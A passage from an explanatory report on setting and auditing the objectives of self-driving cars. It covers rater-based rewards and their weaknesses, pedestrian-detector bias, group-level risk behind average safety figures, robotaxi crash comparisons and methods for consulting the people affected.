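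A system called Poutine has already been trained with the Rater Feedback Score as a reward. It scored 7.986, the highest among the systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded trajectory as its reward, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues credit the difference mainly to the reward, but the two systems also had different training data, and HMVLM scored 7.736 without any reinforcement learning. A system trained on a score should do well on that score, so independent measurements of clearance would be better evidence that it drives well.

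Xu and colleagues call the raters "expert" or "trained" but don't report how many there were, what their backgrounds were, or how often they agreed. The raters may be excellent judges of driving, but an outside auditor can't find out whether any of them cycle, whether several people scored each trajectory, or whether one lenient rater produced most of the high scores.

### When "human preference" means one person

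Song and colleagues wanted an evaluator that could identify when breaking a driving rule makes sense. They built 5,730 pairs from NAVSIM scenes, each matching the path a human driver took with an alternative from a fixed library. In one kind of pair, one path strays from the lane centre but makes better progress than the other, which keeps to its lane. In the other kind, neither path breaks a rule, but the human's path makes less progress than the alternative.

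All the labels came from one annotator, the paper's main author, who had more than five years' research experience in automated driving. In the test set, this annotator preferred the human path in 608 of 663 lane-keeping pairs (92%) and 304 of 503 progress-only pairs (60%). The second result shows that one expert preferred the slower path in some scenes and the faster one in others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much people disagree with each other.

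The trained evaluator matched this annotator's choice on 76% of the test pairs. Always choosing the human path would have matched it on 912 of 1,166, or 78%. The evaluator's input doesn't identify the human path, so it can't follow that rule. Still, 76% is less impressive than the comparison with the extended NAVSIM score's 41% suggests, particularly since Song and colleagues chose the pairs to expose that score's weaknesses.

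Most of the training labels didn't come from a person. For lane-keeping pairs, Song and colleagues assumed the human path was better. For progress-only pairs, they used GPT-5, which had matched the annotator on 82% of comparable test pairs. If the error rates were the same in training, about 570 of the 4,564 training labels, or one in eight, would contradict the annotator.

### Removing the cases people find hard

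Sun and colleagues reused these pairs to test DriveJudge. They discarded 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as too ambiguous and kept 862. They explain that in a typical discarded pair, both paths were safe and differed only slightly, such as creeping forward versus standing still.

Their published results allow a rough check on what they removed. One baseline always picks the path closest to the human's, which in these pairs is the human path itself. It was right on 70.53% of the remaining pairs, or 608. The human path had been preferred in 912 pairs before the removal, so taking out 304 pairs reduced the number of human-preferred pairs by exactly 304.

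That is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower human path. The extended NAVSIM score, which ranks the path with more progress higher in such pairs, ranked about 483 pairs correctly before the removal and about 487 after, as expected if Sun and colleagues removed only pairs it had ranked wrongly. The totals can't prove which pairs they removed. But if they removed the ones in which the annotator preferred the slower path, the faster path is the preferred one in every progress-only pair left in the test.

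Sun and colleagues had a sensible reason for filtering, since forcing a choice between two equally good drives adds noise. They also filtered the training pairs, from 4,564 to 3,597. An evaluator trained on the remaining pairs could learn that more progress is always better, and people outside the car are often the ones who care most about it holding back. An auditor should therefore ask for the discarded pairs and count how many favoured holding back.

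### When a model does the rating

DriveJudge uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to decide which driving rules apply in a scene. Conventional software then checks the trajectory against those rules. If the car has to cross a line to get round roadworks, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule. This is more transparent than asking a model for a single score, because an auditor can see which rules the model switched off.

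The training labels for these decisions depend on annotators' yes-or-no answers about whether human drives were reasonable. If the annotators found a drive reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the label marks that rule as irrelevant in the scene. This applies even to the rule against collisions, although the model's written prompt lists collision rules as always critical. When a reasonable drive scores badly for collisions, the cause is often a measurement error, so ignoring the score may be right in that clip. But the label trains the model to treat the rule as irrelevant there, instead of correcting the measurement.

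DriveJudge scored all eight driving systems that Sun and colleagues tested higher than the extended NAVSIM score did, and the best system's score rose from 0.865 to 0.924. The researchers suggest that conventional scores undervalue sensible driving. That probably explains part of the rise, but switching off rules on which a car scores badly also raises its total, whether or not the car drove well. Sun and colleagues propose using DriveJudge as a training reward. Before anyone does, it would be worth counting how often it switches off each rule near pedestrians and cyclists.

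A model can also take over the rater's job completely. In work by Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at 12 candidate trajectories for each scene, described the risks and picked the best. Comparing that choice with the other 11 gave 11 preferences for training. All the policies below first learned to imitate the trajectory that human raters had scored highest:

| Further training | Rater Feedback Score (higher is better) | Average distance from the target trajectory |
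|---|---|---|
| None | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Preferences from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Preferences from Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's preferences produced the higher rating, but the human preferences brought the policy closer to the target trajectory. The researchers suggest that Gemini did better on the rating because it supplied more comparisons per scene, while the human data had only three and could be noisy. Gemini's choices had scored 7.30, hardly more than the 7.23 for the trajectories to which the original driving model assigned the highest probability, so there is little evidence that Gemini judges driving especially well.

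The researchers illustrate the improvement with a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing the street outside a crosswalk. The earlier policies held back, while the one trained on Gemini's preferences drove on, which the researchers call more efficient and human-like. Many drivers would do the same, but nobody asked what the pedestrian would have preferred, and driving like a human isn't evidence that a slower car would have been worse.

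### Two raters and a car that never swerved left

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences to train a policy for 200 unavoidable collisions. In each, the car could keep straight, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters from a college population who had not studied ethical theory chose the more ethically appropriate outcome from each pair they were shown. The researchers measured how often the policy chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians.

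With the raters' feedback, the policy did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios. Without it, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people reward self-sacrifice and dislike actively redirecting harm, and that the policy faithfully learned these preferences.

That may be true of the two raters, but the experiment gives other reasons for the low score. The policy never swerved left, which was the correct action in half the scenarios, but it did swerve right. Neither self-sacrifice nor a dislike of swerving obviously explains the difference. According to one figure caption, the cause was a reward model that fitted noise in the preferences. Also, 90.3% can't be a share of the 40 test scenarios, so the two accuracy figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

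The researchers scored the result by the number of casualties, a rule that nobody had asked the raters to follow. The raters chose what seemed ethically appropriate, so a low score could mean that they had different values, that the training failed, or both. Mbrice and colleagues say that their findings apply only to these two people.

Their reward model uses a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn comparisons into rewards. If R is the total reward of each trajectory, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

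P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose A is a close pass and B is waiting. If one rater always prefers A and the other always prefers B, the formula fits best when A and B have equal rewards, just as it would if both raters thought the two options equally good. Any small reward for progress then makes the system choose the close pass. Developers can detect the disagreement only if they keep each rater's answers separate.

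### What raters believe about the car

Two raters with the same values can choose differently if one trusts the car more. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the longer one is better if it sometimes drifts. A rater who overestimates the car may prefer the cliff road and so train the car to take a route it can't drive safely.

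The preference formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but it replaces reward with how much better or worse each action is, assuming the car then drives as the rater expects. In a simple version, a safe action gives no reward and a risky one leads to a second choice, where the car either wins or loses. Preferring the risky action makes sense only if the car will choose correctly more than half the time. A rater who sees only the first step has to guess how often it will.

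Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a person's mistaken beliefs about a system's abilities can reduce its performance, and their simulations show that assuming a perfect driver is often a poor choice. The best beliefs roughly match what the policy will be able to do after training. In a study with human participants, they also found that using simple priming to change people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

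The briefing given to raters is therefore part of a driving system's training objective. Raters often see trajectories as clean lines on a screen and may assume that the car will follow them exactly. A rater who learns that the car can drift 30 centimetres in a crosswind might stop preferring a pass that leaves a metre to spare. A company could also make raters more tolerant of bold driving by first showing them a film of the car's best performances. A developer can measure the briefing's effect by giving two groups of raters different descriptions of the same car and comparing their answers.

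### What to document

A developer who trains on human behaviour or judgement should be able to give an auditor the following:

- Who drove the demonstrations, under what instructions, in which places and years, and which clips came from an automated system.
- Measured habits in the demonstrations, including passing distances, speeds at stop signs and yielding at crossings, with the local law beside them.
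- Which illegal drives the developer kept, removed or corrected, and why.
- The reason for every takeover, the instructions to safety drivers, and each driver's takeover rate on comparable routes.
- How many raters took part, how the developer recruited, trained and paid them, where they live, and how they usually travel.
- The full rating instructions and briefing, with every revision, and what raters learned about the car's abilities.
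- How the developer chose the scenes and trajectories, including the options that raters never saw.
- Each rater's individual scores and reasons, how often raters agreed, and any discretionary deductions.
- Every pair or clip that someone discarded as ambiguous, with the original label.
- Which labels came from a model, its exact version and prompt, and how often it agreed with several named groups of people.
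- The formula that turns ratings into rewards, with its tolerances in metres and its lowest possible score.

Some of this information is personal, so a developer may have to summarize it or share it confidentially. For example, the developer can list raters' travel habits in a table without names. Public surveys and workshops can then show whether the drivers and raters had the same priorities as the people who will encounter the car on the street.

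## Finding who bears the risk that an average hides

An automated fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still injure more people in one group. In an invented city, human drivers injure 100 people a year. A fleet that covers the same miles on the same streets injures 44:

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child pedestrians | 20 | 24 | +20% |
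| Everyone else | 80 | 20 | −75% |
| Total | 100 | 44 | −56% |

The company could truthfully advertise a 56% fall in injuries, even though injuries to child pedestrians have risen by 20% and now make up more than half of the total, up from a fifth.

A training objective that averages over all scenes, as the NAVSIM score does, can unintentionally produce a driving system that is less safe for children, because few scenes include them.

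### Whether to accept the fleet

Someone who wants the lowest total harm would accept the learned system. Going back to human drivers would spare four children but injure 60 other people. Some of those 60 may be children travelling in cars, so the system could lower a child's overall risk even though it makes walking more dangerous.

Someone who thinks no group should be made worse off would reject a driving system that lowers average risk but raises it for some group. A British principle against disproportionate risk would suggest much the same. Unlike passengers, a child walking to school neither chooses the ride nor benefits from it.

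Weighting injuries can also give priority to the people most exposed without giving them a veto. If one child pedestrian's injury counts as much as w injuries to other people, human drivers cause 20w + 80 units of harm and the fleet causes 24w + 20. The two are equal when w is 15, so anyone who gives a child pedestrian's injury less than 15 times the usual weight would still prefer the fleet.

The company can usually change how the fleet drives. Imagine that slowing down near schools and parks cuts child injuries to 18 but raises other injuries to 30, because impatient drivers overtake the slow cars. The total is then 48, four more than with the original fleet, so the original is still better on total harm alone. But only the slower fleet leaves no group worse off than under human drivers. It is also the better choice if a child's injury is given more than about 1.7 times the weight of any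 other injury. An auditor should therefore ask which alternatives the company tested before arguing over principles.

### How to break the average down

1. List the groups exposed before looking at any results. Include people by how they travel, by age and by disability, and let the groups overlap.
2. Measure each group's exposure as well as its injuries.
3. Compare each group's injuries with those that human drivers cause to the same group, on similar streets at similar times.
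4. Record what nobody can measure yet, with the reason, and leave that cell of the table blank instead of entering a zero.

Groups that are too broad can hide the problem again. If 20 of the other people injured by human drivers were adult pedestrians, and the fleet injures only six adult pedestrians, then total pedestrian injuries fall from 40 to 30. A table with one row for pedestrians would show a 25% improvement, even though injuries to child pedestrians rose from 20 to 24. Choosing the groups in advance stops a critic from searching through dozens of them for one that looks worse by chance.

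Exposure matters because injuries can fall when people avoid the street. If frightening traffic leads cyclists to ride 40% fewer kilometres, and the danger per kilometre stays the same, cyclist injuries also fall by 40%, although those who still ride are no safer. Conversely, if injuries per mile halve but cheap robotaxis double the traffic, just as many pedestrians are injured as before.

### What pedestrian detectors miss

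Before a car can avoid someone, it has to detect them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, tested eight published detectors on street images from four collections. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and one collection already had labels for skin tone. The researchers then calculated a miss rate for each group:

miss rate = pedestrians missed / all labelled pedestrians in the group

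A detector finds a pedestrian if the box it draws overlaps sufficiently with the correct one.

In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed on average about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The difference was only 1.19 points between the sexes and 0.44 points between people with light and dark skin. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, and the detectors also did relatively worse with women in dark or low-contrast images.

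An earlier version reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52 points. Nearly all of it came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which both appeared to miss exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians. The other six showed almost no gap on average. The age and sex gaps hardly changed between versions. The results for children stayed identical for the four detectors designed for pedestrians, so the revision seems to have affected only the four general-purpose ones. When this research is cited as evidence of racial bias, it matters which version the figure comes from.

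The age gap is more robust. It remained when Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults to make the groups more equal in number. They attribute it mainly to children being smaller, because small figures occupy few pixels and are harder to detect. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels were children, so a detector that found every adult and missed every child would still find 97% of these pedestrians.

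Each group's own miss rate matters more than the gap between groups, so an auditor shouldn't simply pick the detector with the smallest gap. A detector called CSP had a gap of about 13 points, but it missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of about 21 points but missed only 5% of adults and 26% of children, which makes it the better choice for both groups.

The study tested camera detectors on single images. A robotaxi captures many successive images of the same child and may also have radar or laser sensors, so the figures can't be read as crash risks. But the study also left out pedestrians who were small in the image or largely hidden, which would exclude many children stepping out from between parked cars.

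### People whom most datasets do not label

Li and colleagues didn't test disability, which they considered too hard to identify consistently from vehicle cameras. According to *PMMA* (2026), a new dataset of people using mobility aids, most public datasets group wheelchair users and people on foot into broad classes such as "pedestrian". Without separate labels for wheelchair users, no one can calculate how often a detector misses them.

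*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an older dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. A detector that does well on these images might still miss a wheelchair user crossing a wet road between cars.

*A wheelchair user crossed the street*, from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, refers to "modeling and anecdotes" of automated vehicles speeding up when they encounter a wheelchair user. This evidence is a good reason to test for the behavior, but it doesn't show how often the behavior happens or whether any current robotaxi does it.

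The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB, 2026) surveyed adults with and without disabilities about automated vehicles and asked whether AI would improve travel on foot. Their hopes and fears are useful, but a survey can't measure whether a car recognises a white cane or yields to a blind pedestrian who can't see that it is waiting.

Reporting results separately for each mobility aid would still hide differences between people who use the same aid. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs looked at pictures of obstructed pavements and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of an aid's users agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of picture and mobility aid. Someone who can't pass an obstruction may have to use the road, so one manual-wheelchair user can be much more exposed to traffic than another on the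 same street.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is the broadest recent comparison. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

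In those years, companies had to report many tiny bumps that human drivers would never report to the police. The researchers read the written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Across all companies, they judged 78% of the 736 crashes too minor to report. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'.

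The results by road user are much less certain. Multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| A pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| A cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
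| A motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

All three intervals for people outside cars include a ratio of 1, meaning no difference from human drivers. The cyclist figure is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction in crashes to nearly four times as many. Across the three groups, Waymo had five crashes, where human drivers would have had about nine. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers for these groups, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in ten.

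The table has no row for children or disabled people, because the researchers didn't divide the crashes by age or disability. The National Transportation Safety Board has since begun investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. That crash is a reason to collect the missing figures, though one crash can't establish a rate. Scooter riders have no row either, because the police data don't identify them.

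Teoh and colleagues also judged the automated vehicle a likely or possible main contributor more often when a crash involved pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people on devices such as scooters. Across all the companies, including cars with a test driver aboard, 20 of the 159 crashes serious enough to report were of this kind. The automated vehicle struck the other party in only three of them, but it was judged a likely or possible main contributor in six, or 30%, compared with 12% of the remaining crashes. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor should look beyond who hit whom. For example, a car that stops abruptly across a cycle lane can contribute to a crash in which the cyclist rides into it.

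Injury crashes fell by 81%, more than crashes overall. This is partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a benefit, but we can learn little from it about the safety of anyone outside the car.

The reductions also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. The transport news site Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference. IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

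Waymo is more confident about people outside the car. Its *New Study* summarises a peer-reviewed analysis of 11 crash types by the company's researchers, and claims better protection for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The IIHS data don't contradict this, because their intervals are wide enough to include large reductions. But the data aren't an entirely independent check, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies supplied the crash accounts.

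### The Gain and Guard rule

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that campaigns against traffic deaths and supports victims, has proposed a rule that limits what an average can hide. Automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than human drivers in any one operational design domain (a set of conditions the system can handle, such as certain roads in clear weather). The organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, explains the rule in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*.

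The gain part of the rule protects large groups well. The invented fleet would fail it, because cutting injuries from 100 to 44 makes the fleet only 2.3 times safer. A fleet that passed could injure at most ten people in total, so it couldn't injure more child pedestrians than human drivers, who injure 20.

Smaller groups have less protection. If wheelchair users suffer one of the 100 injuries caused by human drivers, a fleet could injure ten people, three of them wheelchair users, and still pass. The guard wouldn't prevent this as long as total injuries fell in every domain, because it compares roads and conditions rather than groups of people. A guard for each group would fix this in principle, but it would require the data that are missing.

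The rule also needs to specify what it counts. According to the IIHS figures, Waymo has about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers, a fifth as many injury crashes and one-eleventh as many crashes in which it rear-ends another vehicle. Conner, who mentions Waymo's own claim to be roughly eight to 12 times safer, considers the standard achievable.

If the rule counts deaths, proof will take a long time. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes over 50 million miles proves little. After n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate per mile is below about 3/n. It would therefore take about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash to show that a fleet is ten times safer than human drivers, and about 136 million such miles in one domain to show that it is no worse than they are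 in that domain.

With small samples, whether a system passes the "never worse" guard can depend on a single crash. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. If Austin counted as a domain, the guard, read literally, would ban the cars there, although with one crash fewer their rate would have been about half that of human drivers. A workable rule has to state how much evidence it requires and whether unclear evidence counts against the company or the regulator.

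People who want the lowest total harm also object that the rule would keep off the road a fleet that is five times safer and would cut 100 injuries to 20. Conner replies that a low threshold would itself lead to thousands of avoidable deaths over the coming years. The disagreement depends largely on whether a high threshold makes companies improve faster or mostly delays them, which nobody has tested yet.

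### Harm that crash figures leave out

An opinion piece in Streetsblog lists problems that crash statistics don't capture, including robotaxis that block cycle lanes, obstruct emergency responders or pass stopped school buses. It reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

People harmed by a robotaxi may not appear in any record of it. If a robotaxi blocks a cycle lane and a human driver hits a cyclist who was forced into traffic, the police may record a crash between only the driver and the cyclist. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient waiting for it is on another street. An auditor could ask for the minutes that cars spend stopped in cycle lanes per thousand miles, the delay to each emergency vehicle and every illegal pass of a school bus. Human drivers do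 these things too, so the figures need a human baseline, and a city would have to start collecting that baseline for most of these measures.

### Whether fear counts as harm

Some engineers want safety analysis to cover fear and stress as well as injury. In *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) define psychological safety as the absence of unacceptable psychological losses from interacting with automation. They start with losses such as anxiety or loss of trust, work out which vehicle actions could cause them, and set goals to prevent them.

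The method rates each risk by how severe the effect is, how often people are exposed and how easily they can control the situation. Ratings run from A to D, the most serious, with a category below A for risks that ordinary quality control can handle. Close passes would rate a B if they are very frequent, the cyclist can do little about them and the effect is a racing heart. The same passes would rate a D if they cause lasting anxiety. The engineers would need to hear from cyclists to know which rating is right.

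A team of safety engineers with no experience of the method tried it on three situations in which a monitoring system switched off the automated driving. They identified nine psychological hazards and found the method clear and usable. But the situations came from road tests with no traffic, pedestrians or cyclists. The trial also didn't include a user study, so it shows that engineers can complete the analysis but not that their ratings match what people feel. The published examples mostly concern the person inside the car.

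There are good arguments against counting fear as part of safety. Feelings can be a poor guide to danger. Someone may trust a car that brakes smoothly but often fails to detect children, and fear a safer one that brakes hard. A company could also reduce fear with friendly lights or advertising while the cars stayed just as dangerous. And if fear and injury are added into one weighted total, enough reassured passengers could offset an injured pedestrian.

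These are stronger arguments against combining fear and injuries into one measure than against measuring fear at all. Fear is unpleasant in itself, and it can make people avoid the road, which then makes injury counts look better. A developer can report fear separately, next to the passing distances that caused it, and compare it with people's fear of human drivers on the same street. The injury limit would then apply no matter how reassuring the car seemed.

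Surveys can help show who bears the risk. For example, *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies test automated vehicles, about how comfortable and safe they felt around the vehicles. But a survey of people who still cycle will miss those who stopped because they were frightened, so the sample also has to include people who used to cycle.

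## Gathering views from the people affected

Crash records can show who gets hurt, but finding out how many seconds of delay a wider pass is worth to the people on the street requires asking them. Researchers have used methods ranging from hour-long interviews to a website with millions of visitors, and some of these are much more useful to an engineer than others. Interviews mostly identify what to measure, while asking people to choose between pairs of options can show how much weight to give each measure.

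### Whom to ask, and about what

Questions for the people affected can concern a goal (should the car avoid frightening cyclists as well as injuring them?), a trade-off (how much delay is another half metre of clearance worth?) or a particular manoeuvre (was that pass acceptable?). Almost anyone can answer a question about goals. Trade-offs are harder because the benefits and burdens often fall on different people. The best judges of a manoeuvre are people who have been subjected to it. Nobody outside the development team should have to choose a penalty in points, since even trained practitioners often get those numbers wrong.

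| Group | What they know best | A question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Comfort and the cost of delay | Which of these two rides would you take to work? |
| Cyclists and pedestrians | How a manoeuvre feels from outside | Which of these two passes would you accept every day? |
| Disabled people | Needs that designers overlook | How would you know that the car is waiting for you? |
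| Emergency crews | What gets in the way of their work | Where must a car never stop at a fire? |
| Residents | The effect of many trips on one street | How fast should cars go past the school? |

Emergency crews will often state a requirement rather than a preference, and a developer should write that as a rule instead of a weight. Disabled people need a say in more than getting into the car. Moura's policy brief, *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, examines bias in how the vehicles detect pedestrians and behave in collisions, which matters to people who never ride in one.

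The views of one group of road users can't represent those of the others. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, reviewed research on trust in automated vehicles. In one study, a vehicle's speed and distance influenced cyclists' trust the most. In another, motorcyclists trusted automated vehicles more than human drivers, whom they saw as unpredictable and prone to speeding. Pedestrians generally trusted the vehicles more at crossings with signals.

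A random sample of residents will contain too few people from small groups to estimate their views precisely. If one resident in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a survey of 1,000 people will include about ten wheelchair users, and a 50–50 split among ten people has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 100 wheelchair users, the margin is about 10 points. The survey therefore has to recruit extra people from small groups and report their answers separately.

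The format can exclude people too. Researchers in this field often use videos and pictures, which are of little use to a blind pedestrian. A sound recording, or a test with a real car on a closed road, would let that person judge whether the car had signalled clearly what it was about to do.

### Interviews and value-sensitive design

Interviews are the easiest way to discover what a reward function leaves out. Suryana and colleagues used a typical procedure to study the cyclist scene. They contacted 35 specialists and interviewed 18 of them online for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each specialist described what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then watched the video of the cyclist and explained why the people in it might act as they do. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons.

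The interviews with 12 academics and six people from industry took at most 18 hours, plus the much slower work of transcribing and coding them. They give a designer candidates for the list of attributes, but not how much weight each should have. The most common problem with this method is second-hand testimony, and these specialists may have been guessing at the cyclist's reasons.

Value-sensitive design is an attempt to build such enquiries into engineering. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the design develops. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify who is affected and which values are at stake. In the empirical one, they study those people, and in the technical one, they examine how the design helps or hinders their values. The approach dates from the 1990s and, according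 to *About VSD* on its website, covers both direct and indirect stakeholders and keeps the designer's values separate from theirs. In driving, the passenger is a direct stakeholder and the cyclist an indirect one, although the cyclist may face more of the risk.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) used the method to design a speed controller for a pedestrian crossing that the car can't fully see. The controller estimates how likely it is that someone is crossing and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. The team tested it in an experimental vehicle on a closed course. They assumed that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public will probably judge automated vehicles by similar values. This is reasonable, but it's the kind of assumption that the empirical part of the method is meant to check.

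How engineers encode a value matters as much as the value itself. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), tested a steering controller on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. It compared rule-based mathematics, which resembles an ethics of duties, with cost-based mathematics, which resembles an ethics of consequences. If residents say that the car should respect the line, an engineer can program it never to cross or to cross when the alternatives are worse. The engineer has to choose between these if the interviewer doesn't ask residents which they mean.

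*Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) applies the approach earlier in development, to work out the requirements for a driverless family vehicle whose stakeholders differ widely.

### Workshops and citizens' dialogues

People in a workshop hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Millar, Paz and colleagues turned value-sensitive design into a four-hour exercise because engineers had complained that nobody had shown them how to deal with ethical questions in practice. Sixteen people from the industry, most of them engineers, took part in groups of three or four, with colleagues from the same company placed in different groups.

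They had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk, the speed limit is 25 mph, and a pedestrian at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out. A car travelling at the limit could stop in time by braking fairly gently, slowing by about 2 metres per second every second. But four times out of five it would be slowing for someone who stays on the kerb.

The groups worked through these steps:

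1. List everyone affected, aiming for at least 20 stakeholders in five minutes.
2. Choose three to five of them and write down their goals and values.
3. Describe up to four conflicts by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …".
4. Try to resolve one conflict by satisfying both values fully, satisfying each in part, or giving one up for the other.
5. Sketch a solution and present it to the other groups.

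Before the exercise, some groups had considered the pedestrian and the person in the car, but their lists of stakeholders grew much longer once they followed the steps. Participants liked the method and thought they could use parts of it at work. They also complained that they had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to keep, and worried that their own biases would determine their choices.

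Each participant received a $25 gift card, so the exercise mainly required half a day from 16 people. Its weakness is that the engineers imagined the stakeholders' values. One participant remarked that if you actually asked these people, "they might surprise you". Repeating the exercise with a blind pedestrian, a bus driver and a paramedic at each table would give better evidence of what such people want.

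In *The UnScripted Trip*, Yu, Berrio Perez and colleagues (2026) propose a half-day workshop built around a card game. Players draw cards that give a vehicle a job and a relationship with a fictional passenger, then a card that puts it in an uncertain situation, such as animals appearing on a motorway. Two spinning wheels decide what the passenger does and how the vehicle responds. If, for example, the passenger takes a nap while the vehicle asks someone to take over, the players have to suggest a design and a policy that would resolve the conflict. Yu and colleagues have piloted the game but report no findings from it. They intend it for 20 to 30 researchers, designers and industry staff, so it is a way for professionals to find questions they could then put to the public.

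A citizens' dialogue is larger and slower. The organisers recruit dozens or hundreds of residents who together resemble the local population, brief them with evidence from people who disagree with each other, and give them a day or more to discuss it. An eight-hour dialogue with 100 people takes 800 hours of residents' time, and the organisers may also have to pay for facilitators and a hall. Dialogues suit questions about goals, such as whether driverless taxis should be allowed to slow down buses, because people need time and other points of view to answer them well.

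A dialogue typically fails by producing a recommendation so general that any objective satisfies it. If residents conclude that safety should come before journey time, a developer can agree and leave every weight in the objective unchanged. Ending the day with concrete choices would help. After discussing close passes, residents could watch several versions of the same scene with a cyclist, each with a different clearance and waiting time, and vote on which drives they would accept on their own street.

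### Mass surveys and the Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that shows visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asks whether it should stay on course or swerve, given who would be harmed in each case. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) reuses these dilemmas and describes their design. Each outcome involves one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including children, elderly people and animals. The scenarios vary nine factors, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status.

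By 2018, the site had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. On average, participants preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer and younger people over older ones, but the strength of these preferences varied between cultures. A website can collect answers at this scale very cheaply, but it can't ensure that they're representative, because its visitors are whoever hears about the site and chooses to play.

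Critics object mainly to the questions. Suryana and colleagues explain that automated vehicles are unlikely to face such stark choices in routine driving, but constantly have to decide things like how much to slow for a crossing with poor visibility. The dilemmas also tell visitors to the site exactly who will die, which removes the uncertainty that makes driving difficult, such as whether a cyclist ahead will wobble. A preference for saving younger people is also of little use to a developer whose reward function has no term for age.

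Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that it makes sense to question the engineers who chose a car's objectives, but not to give the car itself a moral duty not to kill. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Chris Gerdes looks to the duties that drivers already owe one another under traffic law for much of the answer to crash dilemmas. Gerdes is a Stanford engineer who worked on both the speed controller and the workshop.

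There are good arguments for the surveys too. Ito (2016), then director of the MIT Media Lab, reported Iyad Rahwan's view that if developers understand the public's priorities, they can train machines to behave in ways society would consider ethical. Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, called this "society-in-the-loop" machine learning. Surveys at least collect views from people outside the company, which trial-and-error tuning does not.

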